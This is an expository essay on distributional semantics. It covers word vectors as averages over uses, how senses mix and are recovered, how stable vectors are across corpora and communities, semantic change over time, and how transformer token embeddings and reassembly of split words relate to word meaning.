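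They tested the recipe on GloVe vectors. They fitted the correction on two thirds of the vocabulary, then predicted the vectors of the remaining third. The average cosine between predicted and actual vectors was about 0.95, compared with about 0.58 without the correction. The correction mainly reduces the influence of very common words such as "with" and "the". So "an abstraction over uses" describes these vectors almost literally, because they are averages of uses, adjusted for very common words.

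The mixture of senses follows from the averaging. If 70 of a word's 100 uses have one sense and 30 have another, the average over all 100 is 0.7 times the average of the first group plus 0.3 times the average of the second. The weights in the theorem are exactly these shares of the word's occurrences. (A later passage in the paper mentions small logarithmic terms that the theorem as printed doesn't contain, so it is safer to treat the shares as approximate.)

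Let the two sense vectors $s_1$ and $s_2$ have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. The word's vector is then $v=0.7s_1+0.3s_2$, and

$$\cos(v,s_1)=\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{0.7^2+0.3^2}}\approx0.92\qquad\cos(v,s_2)=\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.7^2+0.3^2}}\approx0.39$$

The word's vector lies much closer to the more common sense, but the rarer one is still easy to detect. In *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, Svozil (2026) notes that the cosine between random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.06 for 300 dimensions. The rarer sense's cosine with the word's vector, 0.39, is far above that. If that sense accounted for only 5% of the uses, its cosine would be about 0.05, too small to tell from chance.

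Tests on real vectors show the same pattern. In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) used annotations from Wikipedia to group the senses of different words into classes such as food and company, both of which apply to "apple". They then tested whether a word's classes could be identified from its single vector. They found that the vector generally represents a sense well if the sense is frequent, but not if it is rare. A classifier could also tell from the vector alone whether a word had one sense or several. One possible clue is the vector's length, since mixing two unrelated vectors of length 1 produces a shorter one, of length 0.76 in the worked example.

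Arora and colleagues tested the weighted sum in two ways. First, they picked random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of both words in each pair with a single invented word, and trained a vector for it. With ten pairs, the cosine between this vector and the predicted weighted sum was about 0.9. It stayed above 0.7 even with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary. Second, they took real ambiguous words and estimated a vector for each sense from WordNet's definitions and example sentences. The cosine between a word's vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors was between 0.72 and 0.76.

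A random pair of words resembles a homonym, so the first test mainly supports the result for words like "bank". The lower figures for real words may mean that related senses mix less neatly, as the experiments on polysemy suggest. But a paragraph from WordNet also provides little information for building a sense vector, and that alone could explain some of the shortfall.

### Getting the senses back out

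Even when the weighted sum is accurate, nobody can recover the senses from one vector by itself. A vector can be a sum of others in endlessly many ways, just as 10 can be 7 + 3 or 6 + 4. Arora and colleagues get round this by decomposing the whole vocabulary at once, with a method called sparse coding. They look for a set of directions $A_1,\dots,A_m$, which they call atoms of discourse, such that for every word $w$

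$$v_w=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_{w,j}A_j+\eta_w$$

where at most five of the weights $\alpha_{w,j}$ are nonzero and the error $\eta_w$ is as small as possible. They use about 2,000 atoms. The program alternates between two steps. It keeps the atoms fixed while it finds the best few for each word, then keeps those choices fixed while it adjusts the atoms to reduce the total error.

The method works because there are far fewer atoms than words, so the program has to reuse them. An atom close to "shoe" and "jacket" helps rebuild the vectors of many clothing words and accounts for part of "tie". *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017) illustrates the idea with "bow", whose clothing sense should lie near the same atom. Three hundred dimensions leave room for 2,000 atoms because the atoms don't have to be exactly perpendicular to each other. Svozil points out that a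 space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular.

For "tie", the program found one atom near "trousers" and "waistcoat", one near "league" and "championship", one near "goalless" and "equaliser", and one near "wires" and "cables". The fifth was near "soprano" and "baritone" and is presumably a mistake. Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two are often wrong.

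The researchers chose the limit of five, much as others chose five clusters for the uses of "fire". Letting the limit vary with a word's frequency brought no improvement, and raising it mostly added noise. They have better support for the number of atoms. When they reran the program from different random starting points, a large fraction of the atoms reappeared, so these probably reflect something in the vectors. They discarded about 100 atoms that seemed to mean nothing.

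They devised a "police lineup" test to measure how well this works. It uses 200 ambiguous words, with each sense represented by eight related words. One sense of "bat", for example, is "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark". The program is given a word and 20 senses, most of which belong to other words, and has to pick the word's true senses. When it picked four, 65% of its choices were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who had studied English as a foreign language for seven to ten years did about equally well. The program used the word's whole vector as well as its atoms, because 2,000 atoms are too few to separate all the senses in a dictionary.

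So averaging keeps a word's common senses, but recovering them requires other words' vectors. This fits the differential view better than the idea that each vector contains a meaning by itself.

It also answers part of the objection that a point halfway between two meanings of "bank" is a poor place to start. The meanings combine in that point somewhat like two sounds played together, which a trained ear can separate. But a hearer needs to know which sense the speaker has in mind, and Svozil notes that the weighted average doesn't identify the sense of a single occurrence. If the sense is rare, she may not be able to recover it from the vector at all, even though she understands it when she hears it.

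### Whether the models agree with each other

LSA, GloVe and word2vec produce different vectors from the same text. If a word's meaning is whatever the better abstractions converge on, these models should converge. To find out whether they do, researchers trained 44 static models on about 3.9 billion words from the web and Wikipedia, varying the method, the choice of contexts and the length of the vectors. They then ran 33 tests on the models, including synonym questions, similarity ratings, analogies and practical tasks such as judging whether a film review is favourable.

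Prediction models did best overall, though no model was best at everything. Their lead over well-tuned count models was again mostly not significant, and even uncompressed tables with PMI weighting were competitive. For most methods, vectors of 2,000 numbers did no better than vectors of 300. One might conclude from the scores that the leading models had learned much the same thing.

The models agreed little, however, on how similar words are to each other. The researchers took samples of 1,000 words, computed the cosine for every pair of words in each model, and correlated the cosines between models. They included 24 of the static models and three sets of vectors from BERT, a transformer model from 2018. The average correlation between two models was 0.15. It was 0.44 for the 1,000 most frequent words and 0.17 for words that occurred between 100 and 500 times.

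A few poor models pull these averages down, and the prediction models agreed well with one another. Most pairs in a random sample are also unrelated words, such as "chisel" and "Tuesday", and disagreement about how unrelated they are hardly matters. But these points don't easily explain why models agree more on common words than on rare ones. For common words, a defender of the strong view can point to something like a shared abstraction. For rare words, the similarities depend largely on the method, even though speakers easily understand many of these words.

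BERT represents the third generation of models, after count-based and prediction-based ones. The researchers averaged each word's contextual vectors over as many as ten sentences to compare them with static vectors. The best static models still did better on most tests of words out of context, with SimLex-999 among the few exceptions. *Type- and Token-based Word Embeddings in the Digital Humanities* likewise concludes that contextual vectors have not replaced static ones for representing a word's meaning across a whole corpus.

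This doesn't show that newer models contain a worse abstraction, because the comparison used only one transformer, now old, and few sentences per word. BERT also had to build more than 40% of the static models' vocabulary from fragments or treat the words as unknown. Other researchers have obtained more useful word vectors from such models by training the models further on lists of related words, but those vectors are no longer abstractions over uses alone, because someone has specified which words belong together.

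### What a good score is evidence for

Test scores measure how well a word's vector predicts people's answers. A perfect score on some tests would be a problem for the strong view, on which the vector is the meaning. If the vector for "Oslo" predicted exactly how expensive people think the city is, then that opinion would be part of what "Oslo" means.

Grand and colleagues argue that people's knowledge of words includes patterns of co-occurrence, and that these patterns contain knowledge about size, danger and so on. They conclude that the meanings of words include this detailed knowledge. But a person may not know everything that can be worked out from what she knows. Someone who has memorised a telephone directory may not know which surname is the fifth most common in town, even though she could work it out from the entries.

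The conclusion is also in tension with Westera and Boleda's claim that the vector for "elephant" models a concept of the word, not of elephants, because it is a fact about elephants that they are larger than mice. Westera and Boleda could reply that the vector records only how people talk about elephants. But the more facts about elephants we can recover from that record, the less the two concepts differ.

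A program can also score well even when its vectors omit senses that every competent speaker knows. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that poor representation of rare senses did no harm in an application that depends on frequent ones.

The tests also rely heavily on the experimenter. A classifier that finds semantic classes in a vector has learned from labelled examples which combinations of numbers to look for. The projections need no such training, but the experimenter has to choose the words "small" and "large". Svozil similarly argues that reading a property off a language model's vector shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it. A word's vector may be the starting point for interpretation, but in these tests only the experimenter interprets it.

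## What happens to the abstraction when the uses change

A word's vector depends on the texts it was built from. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, compared the nearest neighbours of "marijuana" in three collections. They included "testing", "steroid" and "suspensions" in the sports pages of the *New York Times*, "tobacco" and "caffeine" on a Reddit forum for science questions, and "heroin", "kilograms" and "distribute" in the opinions of a US federal appeals court. Sports reporters, Reddit users and judges presumably all mean the same drug. Antoniak and Mimno conclude that word vectors measure properties of "a curated corpus", not of a language. So anyone who identifies a word's meaning with an abstraction over all its uses has to say which uses "all" covers.

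### Whose uses count

Westera and Boleda allow the abstraction to cover either a whole community's uses or only those one person met while learning the language. The community version also needs a time limit, since someone who hears "awful" today doesn't need to consider its uses from when it meant "impressive". The individual version is meant to suit linguists who follow Chomsky in studying the language in one person's head. One could also abstract over the ideal set of true sentences that Copestake and Herbelot imagine, although nobody has used most of them.

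For a realistic account of the mind, Copestake and Herbelot want distributions based on a single person's experience, but hardly any corpora record this. They guess that an adult hears and reads about 50,000 words a day, which would make the British National Corpus equal to about five years of exposure. "Rancid" occurs 77 times in the corpus and "rancorous" only 20, so such a person would encounter "rancorous" about four times a year. At the same rate, she would need about 2,300 years to encounter the 42 billion words behind the vectors used to rank animals by size.

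Copestake and Herbelot add that a very large corpus drawn from many genres obscures differences in use. Current methods need a lot of text to produce good vectors, so the vectors that do well in tests summarise far more language, and more mixed language, than anyone has met. One person's reading and conversation would be much closer to what she relies on as a hearer, but nobody has yet computed the abstraction over them that the individual version requires.

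### The instability objection

If each speaker has her own abstraction, it is unclear how speakers can share a meaning. In 1992 Fodor and Lepore pressed this objection against holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. If the meaning of "cat" depends on its relations to every other word, a new use of any word changes the meaning of "cat", if only slightly. No two people have the same vocabulary or have heard the same conversations, so no two people would mean the same thing by "cat". It would follow that nobody has ever communicated anything, if communication requires the hearer to grasp the speaker's exact meaning.

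The toy table of animals shows how a change in one word's uses can affect another word. Suppose a fantasy novel about winged cats adds ten uses of "cat" near "wing", raising that entry from 2 to 12 and leaving the others unchanged. The cosine of "bird" and "cat" then rises from 0.06 to 0.25, while that of "bird" and "dog" stays at 0.21. The nearest neighbour of "bird" therefore changes from "dog" to "cat", although the novel never mentions birds.

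Grindrod and colleagues reply with their differential view, which holds that a word's meaning depends on its distances from other words, not on its coordinates. On this view, a word keeps its meaning if its coordinates change but those distances stay the same.

This answers part of the objection, but Fodor and Lepore were mainly concerned with relations between words, and those relations do change. The winged cats don't change the coordinates of "bird", but they still bring it closer to "cat". The reply works only if such changes are usually small.

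### A short story and an encyclopedia

To find out how small they are, Grindrod and colleagues counted each word's neighbours, up to ten words on either side, in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but only 5,317 different ones. Then they added Ernest Hemingway's story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", just under 1,500 words long, and counted again.

Stein uses "glass" twice, and its nearest neighbours in her novel are "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade". Hemingway's story is set in a café and uses the word five times, mostly for a drinking glass. With the story included, the nearest neighbours are "saucer", "waiter" and "table". The closest neighbours of "know" stay in the same order, and its cosine with "understand" rises only from 0.9523 to 0.9528.

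They repeated the test on a larger scale with word2vec. They trained one model on a random sample of Wikipedia articles, about 143 million words in total, and another on the same articles plus the whole *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which adds about 21 million words.

| Word | Uses before | Uses added | Effect on the listed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| "glass" | 2 | 5 | All nine replaced |
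| "know" | 1,405 | 3 | Same nine, same order |
| "atomism" | 9 | 662 | Seven of ten remain, in a different order |
| "can" | Very many | Very many | Same ten, with the last two swapped |

Almost all the uses of "atomism" are now new, yet it keeps most of its neighbours. Grindrod and colleagues suggest this is because "atomism" is rare in Wikipedia, while words like "Aristotelian" and "metaphysics" are common. On their account, once many uses have fixed the relations among the common words, a rare word can move only within the structure they form. A large vocabulary would limit the effect of the novel's winged cats in the same way, since "bird" would have thousands of other relations that the novel didn't change.

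The stability of "know" is less informative. Hemingway's three uses make up about 0.2% of the total, so the list would probably have stayed the same even if he had used "know" to mean "eat". This still answers Fodor and Lepore, who claimed that small additions would change everything. But it shows only that a few uses barely change an average over many, which would be just as true if the average represented the word badly.

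The changes in the rare words are also hard to interpret without a control. Adding another 1,500 words by Stein would have shown how far "glass" moves when neither the author nor the subject changes. Word2vec starts from random numbers, so its vectors differ somewhat each time it runs on the same text. Grindrod and colleagues mention this, but they compare only one model of each corpus.

### Different samples of the same language

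Antoniak and Mimno ran the missing kind of control. They trained 50 models for each combination of method and corpus under three conditions. In the first, they kept the documents and their order fixed. In the second, they shuffled the order. In the third, they drew documents at random with replacement until they had as many as the original corpus. Such a sample leaves out more than a third of the documents on average and includes others several times.

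Shuffling added little variation beyond the methods' own randomness, but leaving documents out added a lot. In one set of federal court opinions, the neighbours of "pregnancy" included "viability", "abortion" and "fetus" in one sample, and "incarceration", "visit" and "birthday" in another. No neighbour appears in the lists for all seven samples that Antoniak and Mimno print, even though this corpus has about 20 million words, roughly as many as the philosophy encyclopedia. Some words were more stable. In the science forum, "selection" was the nearest neighbour of "evolution" in all seven samples shown.

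Two lawyers who had each read a different two thirds of those opinions would have no trouble understanding each other when they talked about a pregnancy. So either the vectors vary much more than the lawyers' meanings do, or lists of neighbours exaggerate the variation. The lists probably exaggerate it, since many words may be almost equally close to "pregnancy", and a tiny change in the cosines would then reorder them. But Grindrod and colleagues use the same kind of list as evidence that a meaning has stayed the same. If a changed list doesn't show that a meaning has changed, a defender of the strong view needs a better measure of sameness.

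Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging the cosines over about 20 random samples. This gives reliable figures for the corpus, but a speaker has only one history of conversations and can't average over others she might have had.

Some of this variation is unavoidable. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, proved a simple result about two vectors, $x$ and $y$, that represent the same word in two independent samples of the same kind of text. If both have length 1, the expected distance between them is

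$$E[1-\cos(x,y)]=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i)$$

The right-hand side adds up how much each number in the vector varies from sample to sample. It is zero only if nothing varies, so two samples will normally yield different vectors even if every speaker uses the word the same way.

For raw counts, the expected distance also shrinks as a word becomes more frequent. Dubossarsky and colleagues confirmed this with 30 random samples of English fiction, all from 1999, so no word should have changed its meaning between samples. The correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was −0.915. PMI weighting weakened it to −0.295, but compressing the table strengthened it again to −0.793, because compression distorts the vectors of rare words more than common ones. The novel-and-story test used raw counts, where the effect is strongest.

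So two people who have each met "rancorous" 20 times, in the same sort of text, should end up with noticeably different vectors. Yet both can understand "a rancorous debate". Perhaps people learn more from 20 encounters than these programs do, for instance by asking what a word means or working out why somebody used it. In that case their abstractions would be more alike than the vectors are, but would rest on more than the neighbouring words.

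### How much similarity communication needs

Grindrod and colleagues require only that speakers' meanings be similar enough, and they draw on the philosopher Mary Hesse. She described language as a network in which every new use shifts the meaning of every other word, "however little". In her view, people communicate where their networks overlap. If you know the word "nada" and I don't, your network has a node mine lacks, but we can still connect "glass" with "table" in much the same way.

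A critic will ask how similar two people's meanings have to be for communication to succeed. One answer from Grindrod and colleagues is that there is no threshold, because communication succeeds to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose you ask whether I like peas, I say yes, and you serve marrowfat peas, which I dislike. We had always meant slightly different things by "peas", but neither of us had noticed until then. Alternatively, there may be a threshold, which researchers could find by observing when people complain that they have been misunderstood.

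Both answers assume that the distance between vectors measures the kind of difference that matters. Fodor and Lepore objected that any two meanings are similar in some respect, so a theory has to say which respect counts. The cosine gives a precise answer, but not obviously the right one. "Hot" and "cold" have similar vectors, as do "chap" and "guy", but a hearer who confused "hot" with "cold" would misunderstand completely, while confusing "chap" with "guy" would hardly matter. Observing complaints could show whether misunderstandings increase with distance, but Grindrod and colleagues report no such study.

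### Two centuries of change

An abstraction over uses ought to change when a word's meaning does. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, tested this by computing separate vectors for each decade, mostly from books published between 1800 and 1999. Because separately trained spaces can be rotated arbitrarily against each other, they first had to line them up. If $W^{(t)}$ is the table of all the vectors for one decade, they looked for the rotation that brings it closest to the next:

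$$R^{(t)}=\arg\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\left\|QW^{(t)}-W^{(t+1)}\right\|$$

The condition $Q^{\top}Q=I$ allows only changes that preserve all the cosines within a decade. After this step, the distance between a word's vectors in two decades measures how far the word has moved.

The method detects well-known changes in meaning. "Awful" moves away from "majestic" and towards "disgusting", and "broadcast" moves from scattering seed to radio. Word2vec vectors from the full English collection moved in the right direction for all 28 known shifts tested.

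Hamilton and colleagues then looked for changes they hadn't specified in advance. They listed the ten words whose vectors moved furthest in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s. With word2vec, they judged that seven of the ten had genuinely changed meaning. "Wanting", for example, went from "lacking" to "desiring". "Romance" was on the list only because some of the scanned books carried advertisements. With compressed count vectors, the list included "male", which they say has not changed in meaning, although its use in discussions of gender equality is relatively new. With PMI vectors, only one of the ten words had clearly changed meaning, and "know" was among the borderline cases.

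"Male" is a problem for the strong view. If a word's meaning is the abstraction over its uses, then the meaning of "male" has changed, because its abstraction has moved about as far as any in the language. Hamilton and colleagues could deny this because they judged the word by other evidence, including the historical literature and the *Oxford English Dictionary*. A defender might accept that "male" has changed slightly, since a hearer today may be quicker to think of equality. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the change seems so much smaller than the change in "wanting". A defender could also reply that a better abstraction would ignore changes of topic, as word2vec seems to do more successfully than PMI. But the researchers needed to know which changes were merely changes of topic before they could tell that word2vec was better. The dictionary is also based on uses, but somebody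 had read and understood them.

Hamilton and colleagues also proposed a "law of conformity", that frequent words change more slowly. If true, it would help explain why a community's most important words stay stable enough to share. Dubossarsky and colleagues tested it by shuffling the texts among the decades to remove any real change. The correlation between frequency and change was −0.747 in the shuffled texts and −0.748 in the real ones. They conclude that frequency probably plays a small role in changes of meaning. According to the survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), researchers have found the same pattern when comparing genres and political actors instead of decades, and whether such laws exist is still disputed.

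### An average over communities

Word use also differs between groups of speakers at the same time. Del Tredici and Fernández (2018), in *Semantic Variation in Online Communities of Practice*, studied three Reddit forums about football, three about programming, and a general sample from the rest of the site. They gave each word one vector shared by all the groups and another for each group, then combined the two to represent the word in a given forum.

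Most words shifted little or not at all from group to group, partly because the design assumes that a group's use of a word modifies a common one. But some everyday words shifted clearly. "Box" means the penalty area in all three football forums, and "scope" has its own meaning among programmers. "Army" shifted clearly on the Manchester United forum, where it refers to the club's supporters, but not on the Liverpool forum or the general football one, so topic alone can't explain the shifts. When Del Tredici and Fernández gave a program trained on one football forum the general vectors for words like "box", it became much worse at predicting the next word. With vectors from another football forum, it became only slightly worse.

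An average over all these groups would place the meaning of "box" somewhere between a cardboard container and the penalty area. That describes neither a speaker who doesn't follow football, and has never needed the second meaning, nor a fan, who knows both but doesn't start from a point between them when she reads that a striker shot from outside the box. A single vector for both meanings of "bank" has the same fault, but with "box" there is the added difficulty that many speakers know only one of the meanings.

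A defender could say that "box" has one meaning among football fans and another elsewhere. The psychologist Herbert Clark similarly thought that each community has its own lexicon, and that two people who meet must establish which communities they share before they know "what English words we can use with what meaning". A hearer would then start from the abstraction for the community she shares with the speaker. This suits Westera and Boleda's idea of a starting point for interpretation, but it requires boundaries between communities, and those are blurred. More than 15% of the members of the football forums belonged to at least two of them. Words with a meaning peculiar to one forum were also less widely used among its members than other words were, so some members of the Manchester United forum may not share even its meaning of "army".

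An average over uses might help strangers, who have to rely on what most speakers share, but the result depends on how much each group contributes. In the football model, the three forums supplied 186 million words and the general sample 50 million, so the shared vector for "box" draws mostly on people talking about football. Counting each speaker equally, or counting what people hear instead of what they write, would give a different result. Defining meaning as an abstraction over uses doesn't settle which way of counting is right.

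The individual version avoids this choice, because a person's own history determines how often she has met each use. Her history also limits how far back the uses go, and the version allows a fan to keep her two kinds of "box" apart. But it leaves the community with no single abstraction that could be the meaning of "box". Each person has her own, similar enough to other people's for most purposes, and when we speak of the word's meaning in English, we are describing roughly what these abstractions have in common.

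## What transformer language models do with a fixed word vector

The abstraction is only meant to be a starting point, from which a hearer still has to work out what the speaker means. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, do something comparable when they process a text. They look up a fixed vector for each item and then adjust it according to the items around it. Westera and Boleda drew this parallel. They pointed out that any neural network that takes words as input must first turn them into vectors, and they located distributional semantics in the network's "first layer of weights". If the parallel holds, a transformer is a working example of the strong view, with the fixed vectors as standing meaning and the adjusted ones as something like speaker meaning.

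### From one row to a vector for each use

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model has a table with one row, called a token embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. In RoBERTa, a model from 2019, the table has 50,265 rows of 768 numbers each. The model starts from the same row for "bank" in "central bank" and in "river bank". Svozil calls such a row "a starting point, not a complete meaning".

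After adding information about word order, the model passes the vectors to its first layer, where a procedure called self-attention mixes them. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three tables of numbers learned in training, which gives the token a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update token $i$, it compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens in the text, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values:

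$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m}}\qquad z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$$

Suppose that in "river bank" the query of "bank" scores 1 with its own key and 2 with the key of "river". The weights are then 0.27 and 0.73. If the value of "bank" is (1, 1), with one number for water and one for money, and the value of "river" is (2, 0), the result is (1.73, 0.27). In "savings bank", with a value of (0, 2) for "savings" and the same scores, it is (0.27, 1.73). (Real models also divide the scores by a constant before working out the weights.)

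Each layer does this several times in parallel, with different learned tables, so one "head" can specialise in grammar, for example, and another in finding what a pronoun stands for. The layer combines the results, adds them to the vector it started with, and passes each token's vector through a small feed-forward network. The next layer does the same with its own tables. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each. The final output for each token is its contextual vector.

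Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, gave RoBERTa sentences that readers tend to misread at first, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", adding one word at a time and recording how far the vectors of the earlier words moved. The movement was disrupted around the point where readers have to start again, and even the first word's vector contained signs of this.

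In RoBERTa and BERT, each token's vector can depend on the whole text. In the GPT models and most chatbots, it can depend only on the token itself and what comes before it. When such a model processes "The bank was muddy", the vector for "bank" cannot reflect the word "muddy". Anything the model infers about the bank after that point must be in the vectors of later words. So a word's contextual vector matches what the speaker means by the word less closely in these models than in BERT.

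### Between contextualism and minimalism

Grindrod assumes that a transformer interprets sentences and that the interpretation lies in the contextual vectors. He asks which philosophical theory of context and meaning the transformer would then implement.

Contextualists hold that what any expression contributes to a statement depends on the occasion as well as on its standing meaning. In an example from the philosopher Charles Travis, someone has painted a plant's brown leaves green. "The leaves are green" seems true if a decorator wants something to match the curtains, and false if a botanist is trying to identify the plant. Radical contextualists, as Grindrod uses the term, go further and say that standing meanings are the wrong kind of thing to be part of what a speaker says, so context must always turn them into something else. Cappelen and Lepore use the term more broadly, for the claim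 that every expression is sensitive to context. Minimalists think that each sentence also has a literal content, which its words and grammar determine with very little help from context. For a minimalist, "The leaves are green" has the same literal content in both conversations, even if the speakers want to convey different things.

Transformers fit the contextualist view of how much context matters. Self-attention changes practically every vector it receives, even if nothing in the token embedding requires context the way "I" requires a speaker. But Grindrod denies that the design is radically contextualist, because token embeddings and contextual vectors are the same type of object, lists of numbers of the same length. He rejects an eliminativist reading for a similar reason. Anyone who says that a token embedding is only a record of usage, and so not a meaning, would have to say the same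 of the contextual vectors computed from it.

The design isn't minimalist either, because the model almost always changes the standing vector and has no obvious place for a constant sentence meaning. For example, the vectors for "Birds fly" change if the sentence follows "London is the capital of France". Grindrod concludes that transformers fit a position philosophers had overlooked, in which each word has a full standing meaning that never appears unaltered in an interpretation.

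The argument from format is weak by itself. A telephone number and a price can both be strings of eight digits, but you can't pay with a telephone number. Grindrod anticipates the objection that token embeddings may be deficient even though they have the right format, and he answers it with evidence about what they contain. These are the nearest neighbours of two token embeddings in BERT, with their cosines:

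| "horse" | | "rock" | |
|---|---|---|---|
| horses | 0.68 | rocks | 0.60 |
| dog | 0.43 | stone | 0.46 |
| cattle | 0.38 | metal | 0.38 |
| cow | 0.37 | pop | 0.37 |
| animal | 0.37 | rocky | 0.36 |
| animals | 0.36 | stones | 0.36 |
| dogs | 0.36 | punk | 0.34 |
| bike | 0.35 | boulder | 0.34 |

The neighbours of "horse" are mostly animals, plus something else people ride. The neighbours of "rock" come partly from geology and partly from music, and one of them, "metal", could belong to either. Grindrod admits that using one vector for all of a homonym's senses is counterintuitive. Critics of listing a word's senses separately complain that this treats the related senses of "book" as if they were unrelated, like those of "bank". Transformers make the opposite mistake by giving "bank" one core meaning that context modifies.

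The list for "rock" fits a blend of senses, like the one found in static vectors, better than it fits a single prototype, since no single prototype is close to both boulders and punk. The list is therefore also evidence against the suggestion in *Why transformers are obviously good models of language* (2024) that a token's embedding reflects the word's prototypical meaning.

So transformers do start from a point between a word's unrelated meanings, and they still process the word successfully. But as with the software that finds objects in photographs, much of the information that distinguishes rock music from rocks may be stored in the later layers rather than in the starting vector.

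### What training puts into the table

A transformer's constant starting point is a design choice. A network can calculate only with numbers, so it needs some way of turning text into numbers, and designers usually choose a table with one row per token. What the rows contain after training is an empirical question. They could be mere labels that identify the token for the later layers, and in that way eliminativism about word meaning could be true of a transformer.

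Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, tested this by sorting RoBERTa's token embeddings into 200 clusters. They set aside 74, mostly symbols and parts of words, and judged 67 of the other 126 to be clearly united by meaning. One contained "smell", "scent" and "aroma", another "vampire", "monsters" and "dragons", and another "split", "divided" and "separated". Other clusters grouped tokens more by capital letters, parts of speech or endings such as "-ing". So the embeddings are much more than labels, although they mix meaning with spelling and grammar, much as Westera and Boleda's concept of a word does.

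The two researchers chose the number of clusters and named them by looking at the words, so 67 is a rough figure. They also concede that the line between meaning and knowledge of the world is blurred here. One cluster held "Trump", "Obama" and "Putin", and the fact that these names belong to politicians is arguably knowledge of the world rather than part of what the names mean.

Training also gives some support to calling a row an abstraction over uses, because many uses each move the row a little, as in word2vec. According to *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025), a row can change only when its token appears in the current training batch, except in models that reuse the same table to score their predictions. In those models, a row also changes when the model gives its token probability where another token is correct.

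But each move also depends on the later layers, which training adjusts at the same time. The row comes to hold whatever is useful to those particular layers at the start, and it can leave out anything they supply. Replacing RoBERTa's table with one from another model of the same width would produce gibberish, even if "horse" had the same neighbours in both tables.

RoBERTa's table of word vectors has 50,265 × 768 numbers, or about 38.6 million, so it is a substantial part of the model. Grindrod and Grindrod mention that each word has only 768 numbers, against tens of millions in the rest of the model. But all words share those millions, so the comparison doesn't show that the vectors do very little.

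Researchers have also replaced the learned rows with other vectors. Grindrod cites a study in which word2vec vectors served as a transformer's token embeddings with no loss of accuracy in classifying documents, as one would expect if the two kinds of vector contain much the same information. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) describes a model in which each row was computed from a picture of the token's written characters and kept fixed during training. The rows clustered by token length and showed no grouping by meaning, so anything such a model captures about meaning must arise in later layers. A transformer can therefore start from a fixed vector for each token that contains nothing like a standing meaning. Ordinary training puts meaning into the rows because this helps prediction, but the architecture doesn't require it.

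### Words that have no row

The parallel with the strong view is weakest for words that the tokenizer splits. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The table has a row for each piece, and those rows reflect every word in which the pieces occur. It has no row for "unhappiness", so the first layer contains no abstraction over the uses of that word.

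Kaplan and colleagues found that models reassemble such words within the first several layers, at the position of the last piece. They tested Llama 2, a 32-layer model, on 10,000 English words of two to four pieces each and an equal number of nonwords made by shuffling the pieces. In the first layers, a simple classifier could hardly distinguish words from nonwords using the last piece's vector. By layer 13, it was right 89% of the time. It reached only 61% with the second-to-last piece's vector, which suggests that it was detecting complete words and not just pieces that often occur together.

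They then tested whether the vector identifies the particular word. They took the vector of a word's last piece from one layer and inserted it into a new prompt, in place of a word the model had to repeat. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced every piece of the right word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

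The feed-forward networks appear to do much of the reassembly of split words. When Kaplan and colleagues split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing", the vector for "ing" came to match the embedding of "eating" 85% of the time. This fell to 18% when they deleted the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. Deleting the same number of outputs at random made almost no difference. In a similar test, they split the names of countries in two and asked the model for the capital. It was right 88% of the time with nothing deleted, 74% after random deletions and 41% after deletions that targeted the country's name.

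They describe this as retrieval from an "inner lexicon", stored in the feed-forward networks and larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, think the model computes the word instead of looking it up. They took words that are single tokens in Llama 2, split them in two, and measured how close the last piece's vector came to the intact word's vector near the top of the model. Some splits came much closer than others. "Po" and "or" give a cosine of 0.91 with "poor", while "err" and "or" give 0.48 with "error".

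The failures affect what the model predicts next. If "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", as it does for the intact word. But if it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

To find where the pieces are combined, Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one component from a successful split into a failed one. In pairs that share the last piece, such as "po-or" (successful) and "err-or" (failed), copying the self-attention output of the model's second layer moved the failed vector 53% of the way to the other word. In pairs that share the first piece, such as "fo-lder" and "fo-od", copying the self-attention output barely moved it, but copying the feed-forward output of the same layer moved it 53% of the way. So self-attention brings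 in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one. The same two steps appeared in twelve models, within the first 6% to 30% of their layers.

They argue that the feed-forward network does not perform a lookup, because its effect is gradual. As they scaled its output from zero to normal strength, the cosine with the intact word rose steadily from 0.78 to 0.95, without the jump they would expect from retrieving an entry. This may not settle the matter, because they scaled output the network had already produced, and scaling a retrieved entry might also increase its effect gradually.

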